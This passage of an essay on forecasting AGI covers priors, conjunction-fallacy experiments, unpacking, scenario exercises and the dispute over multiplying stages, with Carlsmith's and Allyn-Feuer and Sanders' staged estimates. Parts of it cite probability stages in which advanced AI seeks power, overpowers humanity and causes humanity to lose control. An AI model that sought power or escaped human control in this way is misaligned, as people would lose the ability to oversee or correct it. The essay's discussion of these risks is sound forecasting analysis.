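Being 99% confident that AGI won't arrive in the next year is close to what the priors already imply, or even less confident. The same confidence over the next seven years requires evidence against AGI of about 10 to 1 under Laplace's rule, or 2 to 1 with the lower prior. Over seventeen years, the horizon of a published estimate that puts the probability of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, it requires 24 to 1 and almost 5 to 1, respectively. These ratios are what must remain after subtracting all the evidence in AGI's favor.

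Some skeptics go much further and put the probability of AGI by the early 2030s well below 0.1%. Getting down to 0.1% for a seven-year period requires evidence of about 100 to 1 against AGI under Laplace's rule, 19 to 1 with the lower prior, and more than 6 to 1 even with a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the bottom of Davidson's range. These skeptics argue that language models learn too inefficiently and handle new situations too poorly to become AGI, that larger models will bring diminishing returns, and that any replacement would take more than seven years to develop.

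The prediction that AGI won't arrive is conjunctive, because it comes true only if every route to AGI fails. If language models have a 3% chance of leading to AGI by then and some other approach independently has a 2% chance, the total is about 5%. A total below 0.1% requires both chances to be below 0.1%. It is especially hard to justify a chance that low for other approaches. In 2018, large language models were a minor research topic and AI struggled with school science tests, yet by 2025 such models were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This doesn't show that a new approach would reach AGI as quickly, but people who would have called that progress almost impossible in 2018 should not rely on the same intuition to put the chance below 0.1%.

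A forecaster can also take early arrival seriously without expecting it. For example, someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, a 50% chance within twelve, and a 10% chance of taking more than a century or never arriving. Laplace's rule gives about 4% within three years and 14% within twelve. Raising these to 10% and 50% requires evidence of about 3 to 1 and 6 to 1, respectively, which is far from extreme.

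The main argument for such a broad forecast is that well-informed people disagree about the date, and a narrow forecast implies that most of them are badly wrong. This is a reason to doubt both someone who is 99% sure that AGI will arrive within two years and someone who is 99.9% sure that it won't arrive within seven. It is a weaker reason to doubt a forecast with a median two years away, because that forecast may still leave plenty of probability for the 2030s and later.

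### When the argument itself may be wrong

The correction for a possibly flawed argument, which raised the one-in-a-billion risk in the earlier example, also limits how extreme a forecast about AGI can be. If a model gives AGI a 0.1% chance by some date, and a forecaster trusts the model with 90% confidence but would say 20% without it, the overall probability is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

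Nearly all of this probability comes from the 20% fallback, so lowering the model's estimate from 0.1% to 0.01% would barely change it. To justify a much lower probability, the forecaster would need better reasons to trust the model or to lower the fallback.

Ord and colleagues estimate how far to trust an argument by dividing it into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model has a 95% chance given an adequate theory, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has an 89% chance of being sound. Even 99% may be too high for the calculations. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, they find that 1% to 2% of drug doses contain an error, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws in about 11% of their statistical results. Extreme probabilities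 have also failed in US congressional elections, where results that standard statistical models predict once in 10,000 elections have happened almost every year.

A flawed model might give a probability that is too high instead of too low. Ord and colleagues respond that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. Lotteries are one exception. Someone with one ticket in a billion-ticket lottery may misunderstand how the draw works, but the actual rules are no more likely to favor that ticket than any other, so the estimate remains one in a billion.

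The fallback also explains why the correction affects short and long periods differently. With 90% trust in a model and Laplace's rule as the fallback, the model's 0.1% probability for the next two years becomes about 0.4%, which still means more than 99% confidence that the event won't happen. The same 0.1% for the next seven years becomes 1%, ten times the original figure. With 95% trust, the seven-year probability would still be more than 0.5%.

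Doubt about the argument lowers a near-certain forecast that AGI will arrive soon by much more. If an argument gives a 99.9% chance within two years and deserves 90% trust, the overall probability is only about 90%, because the probability if the argument is wrong is less than 3%. An overall probability of 99% would require more than 99% trust in the argument. With 90% trust, a 50% forecast for two years falls to about 45%, and a 10% forecast falls to about 9%.

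A second argument can justify greater confidence if its flaws are independent of those in the first. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is then only 1%. Independence is hard to achieve because arguments about AGI often share an assumption. If two skeptical arguments both depend on the assumption that language models can't learn continually from experience, a single discovery could show that both are flawed.

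## Experiments on how people judge combined events and detailed scenarios

A forecaster who knows the rules of probability still has to estimate the probabilities, and people's estimates for combined events often break the conjunction rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems in which a detailed statement sounds more likely than a simpler one that must be true whenever the detailed one is.

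### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

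In a less obvious version, people ranked eight statements about Linda, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a feminist bank teller. Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability.

Tversky and Kahneman also separated the two statements, so that nobody saw both. Undergraduates gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. Those who saw both statements gave exactly the same average ranks. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the overlap and correct themselves, so they tried a series of versions that made it harder to miss:

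| Version | Participants | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

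Training in statistics helped only when the overlap was easy to see. On the list of eight, the doctoral students did no better than beginners.

### Resemblance and causal stories

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people answer an easier question. They judge how well Linda fits their picture of a bank teller, which is called representativeness, instead of estimating how probable it is that she is one. Another group of students ranked the eight statements by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each class, and their average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the ranks for probability. When the description was removed and Linda was called a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

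Experts also made this error in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case histories, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, while shortness of breath is typical. In problems like this one, an average of 91% of the answers ranked the combination of both symptoms above the unusual symptom alone.

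A detail can also make a statement more convincing by supplying a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr. F. at random. Of these students, 58% judged it more probable that Mr. F. has had a heart attack *and is over 55* than that he has had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the person over 55 was a different man, Mr. G. The combined statement was just as detailed, but Mr. G.'s age did not help to explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

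Technology scenarios get much of their appeal from causal links of this kind. For example, "AI takes over AI research, and progress accelerates in 2028" includes an explanation that "AI progress accelerates in 2028" lacks.

### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

The experiment closest to technology forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in 1983.

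The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. The same participants' average was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for a dramatic rise in oil prices together with that fall. In a similar study of 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

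Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion, and this high conditional probability raises people's estimate that both will happen, even though the invasion itself is unlikely. In terms of the chain rule, people give too much weight to P(B given A) and too little to P(A).

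However, these results don't show which estimate was wrong. The forecasters may have overestimated the chance of an invasion followed by a break, or the group asked only about the break may have given too low a figure because they didn't think of Poland. Since nobody saw both questions, no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers.

### What "probable" and "and" mean

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer think many people who fail the Linda problem interpret it differently from the experimenters. In everyday language, "probable" can mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence". The description of Linda is unnecessary if the question is about mathematical probability, so people who assume the description is relevant may conclude that the question is about something else.

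In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German. Fifteen violated the conjunction rule, and twelve of them offered no mathematical meaning. In another experiment, students first judged how typical Linda is of each group, which gave them a use for her description before the probability question. This reduced the error rate from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

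Asking how many people belong to each group has an even larger effect. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda fit each description, nobody broke the rule. Across the studies they reviewed, the median error rate was 87% when people ranked probabilities and 17% when they estimated frequencies. They attribute a little under half of this gap to the difference between ranking and estimating, and suggest that the clearer meaning of "frequency" explains the rest.

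Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make fewer of these errors when they estimate counts instead of percentages. In another version of the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who are over 55 and have had a heart attack than for all men who have had one. When asked how many of 100 men were in each group, 25% made this error, and 11% did so when they also estimated how many were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that picturing individual people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other.

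Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to test their disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. One of Hertwig's objections was that "bank tellers and feminists" might mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does in "we invited friends and colleagues". Hertwig expected the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the effect, and Kahneman expected the effect to remain. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. The table shows the average answers:

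| Experiment | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, with one other category to judge | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, with no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, with five other categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, with no other category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's prediction held only in the 2001 experiment that had no other category. Kahneman said this result completely surprised him, and suggested that people read a phrase more carefully when they see it alone. In the much larger 2021 experiment, people also saw the phrase alone, but the effect was as strong with the clearer wording as with the ambiguous one.

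The effect doesn't appear for every description. Both teams asked about James, a rebellious dropout from a family of artists. In the 2021 experiment, people estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like James are Republicans and that 15.2 are Republicans and artists, which is consistent with the conjunction rule. The 2001 results for James were mixed.

The objections about language therefore explain part of the high error rate for Linda but not the whole effect. They can't explain the results of a betting game in which Tversky and Kahneman rolled a die 20 times. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and players could win $25 if their chosen sequence appeared. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't appear without it. The question didn't use "probable" or "and",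 and the California flood question didn't use "and" either.

### Language models

An AI model that has read about the Linda problem may know the answer without being able to apply the rule elsewhere, so researchers change the problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) asked a model called Jev whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original problem and incorrectly in all 500 runs of an edited version, where it gave the correct answer an average probability of less than 3%.

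Other tests show a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar problems. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models on many kinds of probability questions. Accuracy averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, and fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised well-known problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. Although the description now contains the answer, OpenAI's o1 model still reasoned incorrectly.

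In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), six language models played survey respondents, and all six made the same error as people, rating the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller. Human respondents rated the two at 3.38 and 2.43 on average, and four of the six models had a larger gap. Because the models' task was to answer as people would, this result doesn't show how they would answer otherwise.

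These tests show that a correct answer to the Linda problem is poor evidence that a model will give consistent probabilities for an unfamiliar scenario, though none of them involved a technology forecast. A user can check a model's consistency by asking for the probability of the whole scenario and of each part in separate conversations.

### Long plans and many routes

People can overrate a combination without breaking the conjunction rule. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice of bets, which Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an article first published in 1974, describes:

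- Draw one marble from a bag that is half red, and win if it is red. The chance is 50%.
- Draw seven times from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, and win if *every* marble is red. The chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%.
- Draw seven times from a bag that is 10% red, again putting the marble back, and win if *at least one* marble is red. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

Most people preferred the bet on seven reds in a row to the bet on a single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least one red in seven, which is the reverse of the order of the odds of winning. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from the chance of red on any one draw in the seven-draw bets, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough for the number of draws.

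A technology plan with seven steps, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, is like drawing seven reds in a row, so people will tend to overrate its chance of success. Seven independent routes to the same technology, each with a 10% chance, are like needing only one red, so people will tend to underrate the chance that at least one works. They will also tend to overrate the chance that all seven routes fail, which is equivalent to drawing seven reds in a row. The experiment therefore suggests that people are too confident in a particular path to AGI and not confident enough that some path will work.

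### Unpacking

Describing an event in more detail can raise the probability people assign to it, even when the details add no conditions. In one experiment, people estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States are from natural causes. Others estimated 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for all other natural causes. These three categories cover the same deaths, but the estimates for them add up to 73%.

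Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. In *Support Theory* (1994), they propose that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative K is:

P(H rather than K) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(K)]

Listing the parts of a hypothesis generally increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. Random errors might also produce part of this pattern, since they tend to raise estimates of very small probabilities.

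Suppose a forecaster assigns a support of 4 to "AI automates AI research by 2028" and 6 to "it doesn't", which gives a judged probability of 4/10, or 40%. If a critic divides "it doesn't" into a chip shortage, new regulation, a war and diminishing returns, its support might rise to 9, which lowers the probability to 4/13, or 31%. If an advocate instead lists several ways the automation could happen, its support might rise from 4 to 6, which raises the probability to 50%. Each list can change the forecast without adding new evidence about AI.

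The multiple-stage fallacy could arise when people imagine a separate way for the forecast to fail at each stage. Their estimate of the total chance of failure may then grow with the number of stages.

Unpacking can make an estimate more accurate. About nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so the unpacked estimate of 73% was closer to the truth than 58%. If a forecaster has overlooked a real obstacle or route, a list that includes it should change the forecast.

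People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. It listed reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fuel system problem, and ended with "all other problems". People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to this last branch. Another group saw a tree without three of the other branches, whose causes now belonged under "all other problems". To be consistent with the first group, they should have attributed about 47% of failures to it, but they attributed 14%. Automobile experts also paid too little attention to the missing branches.

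If the fault-tree result also holds for AGI forecasts, forecasters will usually underestimate the probability of routes and obstacles to AGI that they haven't listed.

### Scenario exercises

Businesses sometimes hire consultants to make them imagine several different futures, partly to prevent overconfidence. The political scientist Philip Tetlock tried this by asking experts to imagine ways Canada might break up and paths the Japanese economy might take. The economist Bryan Caplan summarizes the results in *Mind Wide Open*.

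Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterward, the average total for Canada was 158%, because each story had made its own outcome seem more likely and the experts hadn't lowered the other probabilities to compensate. If every probability was inflated by the same proportion, a stated 40% would correspond to about 25%. But vivid stories probably inflate probabilities more than dull ones do, so dividing everything by 1.58 would not fully correct the forecasts.

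The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. It had the largest effect on "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, when they worked in their own field. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, but here the hedgehogs avoided the error because they rejected the odd scenarios.

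The loss of accuracy depends partly on which events the experts were asked about. Canada didn't break up, so anything that made a breakup seem more likely was bound to worsen the forecasts. Experts who did the same exercise in 1988 about the end of the Soviet Union might have become more accurate. But probabilities that total 158% are wrong whatever happens, and the error is easy to detect by adding them up.

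These results suggest that a group that spends months writing one detailed AI scenario may come to find it more likely only because its members have imagined it so fully. Writing a second scenario with a slower outcome is not enough to correct this, since it may raise the group's estimate for the slow outcome without lowering its estimate for the fast one.

### "Burdensome Details"

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applied the conjunction fallacy to futurism. He warned that futurists might produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories", and that readers might accept a whole package of claims because a few are well supported. In his example, China rejects an international agreement on nanotechnology and an arms race follows. A reader should ask how the author knows it will be China.

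Yudkowsky's remedy is to treat every added detail as a burden. He cites a study in which 68% of people thought President Reagan more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. People seem to average the two claims, so that the believable one makes up for the unbelievable one. If the support for unwed mothers has a chance of 1 in 16 and the cuts have an independent chance of 1 in 2, the chance of both is their product, 1 in 32.

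The advice to look for separate evidence for each detail follows from the conjunction rule, so it would be sound even if nobody had ever made the error. For example, Patel's evidence that AI will soon match the best AI researchers is not in itself evidence that automated research will bring AI to expert level in every other field by 2030.

Yudkowsky's more specific claims go beyond the experimental evidence. He writes that a series of experiments ruled out the alternative explanations, but Mellers and colleagues found that changing the wording or context could eliminate the effect, and the 2021 replication found it for Linda but not for James. He also says that the forecasters in Istanbul should have reduced their probability for the invasion and suspension by a factor of at least four, but the published averages differ by a factor of 3.4, and those for the oil and flood questions by 1.6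 and 1.4. The forecasters could also have become consistent by raising their estimate for the suspension alone instead of lowering the one that included the invasion, and Yudkowsky suggests that thinking of possible reasons for a suspension might have helped them.

The number of details in a scenario is also a poor guide to how much they should lower its probability. If AI companies automate their research by 2028, they will almost certainly use large numbers of chips, so adding the chips to the scenario barely lowers its probability. Adding that a particular company does it first may cut the probability by more than half. Someone who lowers the probability by a fixed amount for every added detail risks committing the multiple-stage fallacy, which Yudkowsky also warns against.

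One reader replied to Yudkowsky that people who write detailed scenarios usually mean "something like this will happen" and use the specifics to make a general idea clear. If so, the low probability of the full story matters much less. The full story may have a 1% chance of coming true while its main event, which can happen in many other ways, has a 50% chance. Critics who cite the 1% are arguing only against the claim that the whole story will come true.

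The same reader accepted that some people will mistake the illustrative details for the claim. Authors can reduce this risk by stating which events they are predicting and giving a probability for each, so readers know which details the forecast depends on.

### From the laboratory to technology forecasts

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they caution that the results don't show how common such errors are. The 85% error rate on the Linda problem therefore doesn't mean that 85% of AI forecasts contain the same mistake. The professional forecasters provide more relevant evidence, but they answered short questions about political and economic events in the following year. They also chose from nine fixed answers, with none between 0.1% and 0.5%, so the difference between 0.14% and 0.47% is less than one step on the scale. If a forecaster puts AGI by 2030 at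 40%, a causal story can't triple that probability, and nobody knows how much it would raise it, if at all.

Most of the experiments also measured whether people's answers were consistent with one another, which is different from being accurate. Someone who gives AGI by 2028 a 90% chance, and AGI by 2028 through language models an 80% chance, obeys the conjunction rule but may still be far too confident. Another forecaster could break the rule, with estimates of 10% and 12% for the same two events, and be much closer to the truth.

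Published technology forecasts are also produced differently from the judgments in these experiments. Forecasters often work for months, state their conditions and receive criticism from colleagues. Many give each stage a separate conditional probability, and the health survey suggests that estimating the parts makes people less likely to overrate the combination. But estimating stages separately can also introduce unpacking effects, and whether it improves accuracy overall is a separate question. Of the experiments on scenarios, only Tetlock's compared experts' probabilities with what later happened, and those forecasts were about the future of Canada and the Japanese economy rather than technology.

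## Estimates made by multiplying stages, and the dispute over them

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and multiplied the probabilities. Trump won the nomination the next year. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used the estimate to argue that nobody should forecast this way. The same dispute later arose over a ten-stage estimate that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%.

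### Three charges against Silver's estimate

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists Silver's six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, delegate accumulation, and the endgame. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures of 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance.

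Yudkowsky's main objection is that people multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones. To estimate Trump's chances at the delegate stage, Silver had to imagine that Trump had already won early primaries and outlasted most of his rivals. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured Trump's position as it was in August 2015. Even people who know to use conditional probabilities may make this mistake, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

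Another criticism is that people avoid high probabilities. To match the market in March, a forecaster had to give something like 80% for the delegates and 90% for the convention. Those figures sound rash to anyone who has read about overconfidence, but someone who refuses to use them can make any event look improbable by adding stages. A skeptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to add more. Some readers replied that overconfidence is the more common problem. But cautious figures for the stages can produce a very confident total, as when Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages and so was 98% sure that Trump would lose.

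The last criticism is that people who multiply stages overlook other routes to the outcome. Trump, for example, won so many delegates that there was no convention fight, so he never had to get through the endgame as a separate stage. Yudkowsky thought this mistake mattered little in Silver's case but had often seen it elsewhere.

One surprising nomination can't show that 2% was wrong, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. The gap between 25% and 75% in March is better evidence, because it concerns the conditional probabilities themselves. But it is a single case, and Yudkowsky chose it after seeing how the campaign was going.

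### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman multiplied the chances of avoiding roughly thirty possible failures, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered each charge. His probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote in the original post said. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He had also tried to imagine the later stages properly. If scientists could scan a frozen brain and run it on a computer, computing would probably be very cheap, so he gave only a small chance that running it would cost too much. He knew of one serious alternative route, physical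 revival, and gave it a less than 0.1% chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic.

Kaufman conceded more to the criticism about cautious probabilities. His first version had so many "other" categories that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure, and he had since cut them back. He denied being a motivated skeptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided before doing the calculation what probability would persuade him to sign up.

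One reader defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. If the early stages of Kaufman's list all went well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that reason would make most of the later stages more likely too. Nobody can look for such reasons at each of thirty stages and adjust every probability correctly, so even a careful forecaster will probably miss some of the connections.

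Kaufman also defended the method in general. Online businesses multiply stages to estimate how many visitors will click on an advertisement, open an account and buy something, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. However, a business can measure each rate from thousands of earlier visitors, while nobody has ever been revived from freezing. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Tournament questions are closer to technology forecasting than online sales are, but this is one person's recollection.

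### Is it a fallacy?

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying stages is not a mistake in itself. Some critics of Yudkowsky's term joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. More seriously, they object that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss an estimate without saying which of its numbers is wrong or which alternative route it leaves out.

An argument about a blogger's estimate of AI risk shows the difference. The blogger, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, multiplied five probabilities:

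- people build superintelligent AI (90%)
- ordinary training fails to make it safe (30%)
- better safety methods also fail (30%)
- no early scare leads people to shut it down (40%)
- it is able to overpower humanity (80%)

The product is 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that each figure was conditional on the earlier ones. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that saying so doesn't make it true. Harms objected in particular to the blogger's habit of giving each stage a middling figure because the future is uncertain. Cautious-sounding figures can also make the disaster look likely. Someone could divide the next century into a hundred years, give humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each, and conclude that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone.

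Harms also pointed out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using an obedient AI to do terrible harm. The blogger had given misuse a separate probability of 8%, so the 2.6% covers only one kind of AI catastrophe. These objections identify particular gaps and, unlike the label alone, can be checked.

### Correlated estimates in Carlsmith's report

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk, in a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six stages. Advanced AI agents become feasible by 2070 (65%), there are strong incentives to build them (80%), and making them safe is much harder than making ones that merely look useful (40%). Some of them then seek power in damaging ways (65%), this grows until humanity loses control (40%), and the result is an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%.

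Several reviewers of the report gave their own figures for the stages. In 2023, a forum author compared these figures and found that reviewers who gave one stage a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too. A shared assumption could explain this, since someone who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly will think both that safety is harder and that a takeover is easier. If making AI safe did turn out to be hard, a reviewer who doubted sudden jumps should doubt them less, and so should also raise the probability of a takeover.

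The author says readers should put almost no trust in this statistical result. There were few reviewers, and the correlations aren't independent, so the usual significance test doesn't apply. The author also left out one anonymous reviewer and had to fit another's differently organized answers into Carlsmith's stages. Even a strong correlation between reviewers wouldn't show that any of them made a mistake, since a consistent pessimist can give correct conditional probabilities that are all high.

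The argument behind the analysis doesn't depend on those statistics. Suppose a trader bets against the market on three companies and loses each time. The trader should hesitate before a fourth bet, even if the reasons for it are unrelated to the first three, because the market has been right three times. Similarly, a skeptic who imagines being wrong about the first three stages should, when estimating the fourth, give more weight to the views of people who were right about them. The author thinks staged estimates come out too low mainly because people don't make this adjustment, and less because they overlook other routes to the outcome. Few routes to catastrophe avoid the stages Carlsmith lists, although people might also lose control to a large system of AIs that are each safe on their own.

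One commenter tried to show that six-stage estimates are almost always too low. The commenter gave a skilled forecaster a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth, then multiplied these to get an 8% chance of underestimating none of them. This argument is itself a six-stage estimate with guessed probabilities. It also ignores that an overestimate at one stage can offset an underestimate at another.

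### Only one path has to work

Technology forecasts are especially vulnerable to overlooked routes. The essayist Gwern has argued that showing one design to be impossible is little evidence against a technology, because inventors need only one design that works. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, compare this to crossing a foggy forest, where boulders may block every path an expert knows, but one open path is enough. In 1920, for example, a *New York Times* editorial declared spaceflight impossible on the grounds that a rocket in a vacuum has nothing to push against, overlooking that a rocket moves by expelling its own fuel.

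Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that a promising path may be blocked further on, or take too long to follow. They therefore tried to choose steps that every path to transformative AGI would have to include.

### The ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at a drug company, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote their estimate for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

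Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and interpret it strictly. The systems must already be working on a large scale by 2043, for no more than $25 an hour including training and any robot body. An AI as intelligent as a person that wrote best-selling books and advised governments wouldn't count if it cost too much to run. They give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones succeed, and they repeat the exercise for 2100:

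| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn tasks faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots are widely available | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation doesn't cause too much delay | 70% | 90% |
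| AIs themselves don't cause too much delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and the five about delays to 38%. The product of the two is 0.4%.

The 40% for learning speed is based on how people acquire skills. A professional spends twenty or thirty years learning from experience, and much of that learning has to happen in order. An AI chef that improves its technique after each soufflé can't bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a person can. If researchers invented human-like learning in the late 2030s, AGIs wouldn't have time to learn most jobs by 2043 unless they could learn from simulations, recordings or many copies practicing at once.

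The 46% for chips and power is the average of seven equally weighted scenarios. In the easiest, AGI needs fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips), and success is 98% likely. In the hardest, it needs over a billion, and success is less than 1% likely. The 70% chance that war does not delay AGI past the deadline is based on an assumed 40% chance of a severe war, most likely over Taiwan, and an assumed 75% chance that such a war would cause that delay.

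### How they reached 16%

Running costs reduce the total more than any other step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start with earlier researchers' suggestion that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. They multiply this by about 1,000, because in one experiment it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single real neuron. They multiply it by another 100 because a neuron also processes information when it doesn't fire. This gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second.

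Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, could do about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second for about $2.50 an hour. At that price, matching the brain would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so the cost has to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

Better chips could provide part of the reduction. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a tenfold to hundredfold improvement, since chip progress has slowed and energy use is approaching physical limits. The rest has to come from AGI needing far less computing than a brain. They think nobody knows how much it will need, so they give 10% to each of ten possibilities, which run from 1/100,000 of a brain or less up to 100,000 brains or more. The table shows how the two uncertainties combine:

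| Improvement in chips | Chance of this | Chance that AGI is then cheap enough | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 100 times | 40% | 20% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 times | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 times or more | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |

The contributions add up to 15.6%, and the remaining 2% chance of no improvement adds almost nothing. But this total depends heavily on how the possibilities are divided. Several combinations cost exactly $25 an hour, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count them as too expensive. Counting them as cheap enough would raise the total from about 16% to about 26%, and the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.6%.

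### Their defense against the standard charges

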